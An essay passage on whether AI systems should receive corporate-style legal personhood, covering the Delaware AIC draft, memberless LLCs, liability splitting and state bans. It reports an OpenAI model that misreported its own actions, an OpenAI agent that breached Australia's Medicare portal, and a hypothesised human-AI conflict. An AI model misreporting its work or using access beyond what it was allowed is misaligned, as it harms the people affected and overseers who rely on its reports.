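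List's condition requires an agent to act on its judgements about right and wrong, so talking well about them, as chatbots now do, would not be enough. Critics cannot easily tell whether an agent has acted on its judgements if it misreports its own actions, as the model that OpenAI scrapped did.

List thinks that neither companies nor the AI systems that existed when he was writing were conscious. In his view, an agent can be responsible without being conscious, but it must at least have the potential for consciousness to matter morally for its own sake. AI might eventually differ from corporations in this respect. He considers it unlikely that anyone could organise a company to process information as a mammal's brain does, but he does not rule out a computer that could.

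His proposals for regulation also treat the two differently. He would let powerful corporations operate in high-stakes settings only if their structures make them fit to be held responsible. He would allow AI systems in those settings on the same condition, or if legal representatives take full responsibility instead.

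## Whether an AI system should get a corporation's legal status

Some lawyers and officials think an AI system could carry responsibility much as a corporation does, either by becoming a legal person or by managing a company that is one. None of their proposals comes from Runciman.

### Someone to sue

In February 2017 the European Parliament asked the European Commission to consider making the most advanced robots "electronic persons", responsible for the damage they cause. Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, counts this among that year's publicity stunts, alongside Saudi Arabia's grant of citizenship to a robot. But the Parliament's proposal addressed a practical problem. If a self-driving car learns from experience and then hits someone, its manufacturer may not have been able to predict the accident, and the passenger wasn't driving. A victim who has to prove that a human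 was careless may get nothing. If the car were a legal person with its own money or insurance, the victim could sue the car.

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025), a paper by researchers at Google DeepMind, treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can assign separately. A legislature could then let an AI system sign contracts and make it subject to penalties without deciding whether it is conscious. The paper also discusses "orphan" systems, which keep running after the people responsible for them have disappeared. The case for personhood is strongest for these systems, because anyone they harm has nobody else to sue.

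Brensing (2026), in *Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI*, proposes a more detailed plan in which an AI system would run an operating company with a restricted purpose, owned by a holding company under human control. The operating company could own property, sign contracts and appear in court, while the holding company would bear ultimate liability and could unwind the arrangement. Brensing is developing a pilot with limited companies in the EU. He argues that once a system pursues goals by itself, naming its developer or owner as the responsible party becomes a formality, because that person did not make the decision.

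However, the law already makes people pay for decisions they did not make, as when an employer pays for a delivery driver's carelessness on the job. Brensing's safeguard also has a limit, since the holding company's owners may have limited liability themselves.

### A company with nobody in it

The American law professor Shawn Bayern argued in 2016 that software could already run a company under US law. In his scheme, someone forms a limited liability company (LLC), whose members can decide how to run it in a private contract called an operating agreement. The founder signs an agreement that requires the company to follow a piece of software's output, transfers the software and some money to the company, then resigns as its only member. If the company survives without a member, it still owns property and can sue, but only the software directs it.

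The resignation is the weak step, because LLC statutes commonly dissolve a company that has had no members for a set period, such as 90 days. Bayern thought that in some states the operating agreement could override this rule. An ordinary corporation would not work as well. *Do AIs Dream of Electric Boards?* explains that corporate managers must be human beings, but an LLC or another non-corporate firm can have a legal person as its manager. Brensing reports that another law professor, Lynn LoPucki, warned in a 2017 reply to Bayern that such companies would help people evade responsibility and commit crimes. LoPucki wanted legislatures to stop software from setting up these companies without proper human oversight.

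Delaware, the legal home of more than two-thirds of Fortune 500 companies, is considering a version that keeps a member. An AI agent would manage an "artificial intelligence company", or AIC, under the Delaware General Assembly's *An Act to Amend Title 6 of the Delaware Code* (2026), a draft bill from June. The company would be the legal person. Its sole member, a human being or a Delaware business, would have to fund it, and it would dissolve if it had no member. The agent would have to record every action.

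The draft also addresses an old difficulty with corporations, which can know or intend something only through human beings. A court would presume that the agent and the company knew anything the agent could derive from its training, and that the agent intended the foreseeable consequences of what it did. A victim would therefore not have to show what happened inside the model.

Delaware's Secretary of State and the founder of Norm Ai, a company that sells AI compliance software, argue for the bill in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (Nay and Patibanda-Sanchez, 2026). They say that a legal identity creates "a defined target to which responsibility and damages can attach". They expect software to trade on its own whatever legislatures do, and argue that if the United States gives it no legal way to operate, the business will move offshore, where no court can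 reach it. They propose a 30-month trial in which every AIC would have to tell its customers that it was a test and officials could shut it down. The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* (2026) points out that the Secretary of State would help run the scheme and Norm Ai is building it. Their involvement is a reason to check their promises against the text of the bill, but it doesn't make the offshore argument wrong.

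### Who answers now

Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make an AI system a legal person, but that none has to and none should for now. If a self-driving car were a legal person, he says, its manufacturer could tell a crash victim to seek damages from the car, which might have no assets. Software also doesn't need to be a legal person to do business. US law already recognises contracts that electronic agents make for their users, and it treats an agent's mistake as the user's, much as a slip of the pen binds the writer.

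He would rather require developers to make their code traceable, impose strict duties of oversight, and demand financial security against harm. If necessary, he would accept corporate structures for AI systems, as long as any limit on liability was transparent and followed ordinary company law. He is therefore closer to Delaware than his opposition to personhood suggests.

Chesterman argues partly that people can trace a corporation's decisions to human beings, whereas even the makers of an AI system may not understand what it did. Runciman would not readily accept the first claim, because he thinks groups are no easier to see inside than other machines. But Chesterman's point about the car doesn't depend on that claim.

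When an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026, the company had to answer for it, and nobody needed to settle the agent's legal status first. The prime minister called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable". According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (November 2026), the government did not hear about the breach until September. That delay was a serious problem, but making the agent a legal person would not have shortened it, whereas requiring OpenAI to report such incidents promptly might have.

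This was an easy case, because the agent had an obvious and wealthy company behind it. But even a company like that may deny that the law applies. *Humans Have Rights. Machines Do Not* (Stanger and Schneier, 2026) describes a lawsuit against Character.AI by the mother of a fourteen-year-old boy who killed himself after months of conversation with its chatbot. The company argued that the law on defective products did not apply because it offered a service. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss the case on that ground.

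### Who pays

Legal status would let a victim sue an AI system, but it would not give the system money to pay damages. Claudio Zucca of the European Investment Bank analyses this problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Solum (2026), *Zucca on Personhood for AI Entities*. Zucca treats personhood for AI as a grant of limited liability and asks whether owners and developers would still take enough care. He worries that an owner could divide a business among many AI entities, because creating one costs almost nothing, and that the entities may all run on the same model and so share its defects.

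The corporation with £200,000 and no insurance can illustrate both worries, although the figures are not Zucca's. Its owner could instead put £10,000 into each of 20 AI entities.

| What happens | Total harm | Entities pay | Victims bear |
|---|---|---|---|
| One undivided company has an accident | £1 million | £200,000 | £800,000 |
| One of 20 entities has an accident | £1 million | £10,000 | £990,000 |
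| A shared defect makes all 20 do the same | £20 million | £200,000 | £19.8 million |

Splitting the business lets the owner keep £190,000 that would otherwise have gone to the victims of a single accident. Zucca would add together the liabilities of entities under common control, so the victims would receive the amount in the first row. But this would not help the victims in the last row, because the entities have already paid out everything they had.

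Zucca would make the model's developer liable for shared defects and require it to hold capital to pay for them. He calculates that a developer would take the right amount of care only if it bore nearly all the loss that the entities' owners could not pay. If nobody could observe its safety work, it would have to bear the full harm its defects caused. He contrasts this with securitisation, in which lenders bundle loans and sell them to investors but must keep at least 5 per cent of the risk. If the developer covered 5 per cent of the £19.8 million, it would pay £990,000 and the victims would still be £18.81 million short.

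Compulsory insurance is a weaker solution than it seems. An insurer can cover 20 unrelated delivery firms because they are unlikely to have accidents on the same day, but 20 copies of one faulty model may well fail together. Insurance regulators also use a 99.5 per cent standard, under which an insurer holds enough capital to survive all but the worst one year in 200. A shared defect with a one-in-300 chance of causing a disaster each year could fall outside that standard. A developer that paid to remove the defect would then still have to hold just as much capital. Zucca concludes that regulators should judge capital rules by the incentives they create as well as by whether the firm stays solvent.

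The Delaware General Assembly draft would at least slow down the splitting. An applicant would need a committee's approval for each innovation it wanted to test, and the Secretary of State would set a minimum amount of capital. However, the duty to fund an AIC would fall on its member, not on whoever built the model. The extent of that duty is also unclear. The draft requires the member to keep adding money so that the company's assets exceed its liabilities, and lets creditors enforce this. Read literally, that could make the member cover the whole £990,000. But the draft also makes the company's debts solely its own, and a court would have to decide which provision prevails.

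In *Artificial Persons in the AI Age*, on Oxford Law Blogs, Susan Watson, a law professor at the University of Auckland, suggests that replacing a human board with AI may change less than people fear, because directors already have to put the company's interests first and don't act on their whole conscience at work. She looks instead to shareholders, who provide the money, have ultimate control and take the profits. She asks why a rule that protects them from the company's creditors should also protect them from liability for all the wrongs the company commits.

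Under her approach, the owner in the second row could have to pay the missing £990,000. That seems fair when one person set up all 20 entities, but it is harder to defend when the owner is someone whose pension fund holds a few shares in a huge developer. And if the owner in the last row does not have £19.8 million, the victims will still need the developer's money.

Runciman's argument mostly helps the critics of personhood. Advocates can draw on his view that an organisation may be responsible even when no single human culprit exists. But he objects to blaming "us" because it lets organisations escape responsibility, and an AI entity with £10,000 could let its developer escape it too. In the Delaware plan, the AI agent corresponds to the overseer in Hobbes's bridge example, the AIC to the bridge and the member to the owner. Unlike Hobbes's owner, though, the member would not normally owe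 what the agent had promised. Runciman's argument also helps Watson less than it helps Zucca, because he wants people to see the corporation itself as the thing that acted.

### Whether rights would follow

Hoel and Aguirre (2026), in *The Rights Monster*, accept that a company's legal personality is a practical device unrelated to consciousness. But they think that almost any rights for AI systems, including the right to run a company, would lead to more rights until humans lost control. They want humans to control every AI system. They would also require developers to register their systems and make the systems' decisions readable in court, so that nobody could use an AI system to avoid liability.

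Hoel (2026), in *Here on the threshold of an AI "rights monster"*, says an AI system that runs a company "inherits all those rights too". This isn't quite right as law, because a chief executive does not acquire the company's rights by taking the job. In practice, though, whoever controls the company's money decides how to use those rights, and American companies may spend money to influence elections. Hoel adds that AI systems can argue for their own rights, which no company can do without people, and that people find AI systems much easier to treat as human than companies.

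The history of American corporations partly supports the fear. A corporation needs to own property and appear in court to do business, but it has no such obvious need for political speech. Verso Books' *Two Problems with Personhood* notes that corporations in the United States drew on constitutional amendments meant to protect formerly enslaved people. In *Citizens United* (2010), the Supreme Court held that corporations had free speech rights that covered political spending.

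The legal historian Adam Winkler finds in *We the Corporations* (2018) that the Supreme Court usually based corporations' rights on those of their members. In 1809, for example, it let a bank sue in the federal courts because of its members' citizenship. Judges who insisted that a corporation was a separate person often did so to limit its rights. On Winkler's account, separate personality was not the main reason corporations' rights expanded from property to politics.

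An AIC would have a member who could claim that restricting the company also restricted a human being or a business with rights of its own, whereas an AI system that was a person in its own right would have no members whose rights a court could consider. The Delaware model might therefore offer an easier path to constitutional rights than the European Parliament's electronic person, although it sounds more modest.

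Companies have also made a free speech argument that doesn't depend on members. Character.AI told the Florida court that its users had a right to receive the chatbot's words as speech. The judge didn't accept this as grounds for dismissal either, but Stanger and Schneier report that OpenAI and Elon Musk's AI company have since made free speech arguments of their own. A ban on AI personhood would not end the dispute, because these companies can seek protection for a chatbot's output without the chatbot being a legal person.

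Others want AI systems to have legal status because of the rights it would bring. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that humans and advanced AI systems are heading for a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, though both would be better off at peace. They would give AI systems the basic private-law rights that corporations have, such as the right to make contracts. A system that could trade and keep what it earned would have something to lose from a conflict. The argument is about human safety, so one can accept it without believing that AI systems deserve rights. But it depends on the system valuing continued trade more than what it could take by force, and property would also give a hostile system more resources for a fight.

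Pasquale (2024), in *Debunking Robot Rights Metaphysically, Ethically, and Legally*, agrees that corporate rights are the best analogy for robot rights but draws the opposite lesson. In this account, corporate rights have mainly increased the power of capital at the expense of workers, consumers and voters, so rights for machines would mostly benefit the companies that own them.

Runciman's arguments support the opponents here too, though less decisively. His fear that corporations can copy themselves beyond the reach of regulation applies more strongly to companies that need no staff, and he worries that artificial agents may cooperate without considering human beings. But he also thinks governments can change how corporations work when they have the political will. Someone who shares that confidence could support a trial with an end date and expect a legislature to stop it. His work offers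 little to either side on whether AI systems deserve rights for their own sake, because he defines artificial agents by what they can do.

### Bans and a draft

Several American states have barred AI personhood. Idaho did so in 2022, North Dakota in 2023 and Utah in 2024, according to The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026). Oklahoma's House of Representatives passed a similar bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and JD Supra's *Proposed State AI Law Update* (2026) reports that Tennessee's legislature had passed one by 20 April. In November, Hoel and Aguirre counted at least four states with bans.

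Cody Maynard, the Oklahoma bill's sponsor, argued that AI is a man-made tool and "should not have any more rights than a hammer would", as quoted in SAN's *States rush to deny AI personhood*. A corporation is also a man-made tool, and it has far more rights than a hammer, so this is a weak reason to deny AI rights. Some bills also mix two questions. Ohio's *House Bill 469*, as listed by the state's House of Representatives, would both declare AI systems "nonsentient" and deny them legal personhood. A legislature can decide who may own property, but it can't determine by vote whether a system has experiences. The Regulatory Review criticizes laws of this sort for closing the question permanently, although a later legislature could repeal them.

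AI systems have no legal personality in Britain. In its 2025 discussion paper *AI and the Law*, the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales, raised the possibility of granting it as one way to deal with gaps in liability, but did not recommend it.

Quinn's *Delaware wants to let AI run companies, as a test* (2026) reported on 19 November that Delaware's bill was still a draft and had not reached the state legislature. James Comer, who chairs the House Oversight Committee, had already written to Delaware's governor on 26 October to ask for documents about it, according to TechSpot's *Congress is questioning Delaware's plan to let AI agents run companies* (2026). Quinn notes that the bill would exempt many of the records that companies give the regulators from the state's freedom of information law. A customer could learn from an AIC's name that software ran it, but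 might not be able to find out how earlier tests had gone wrong.
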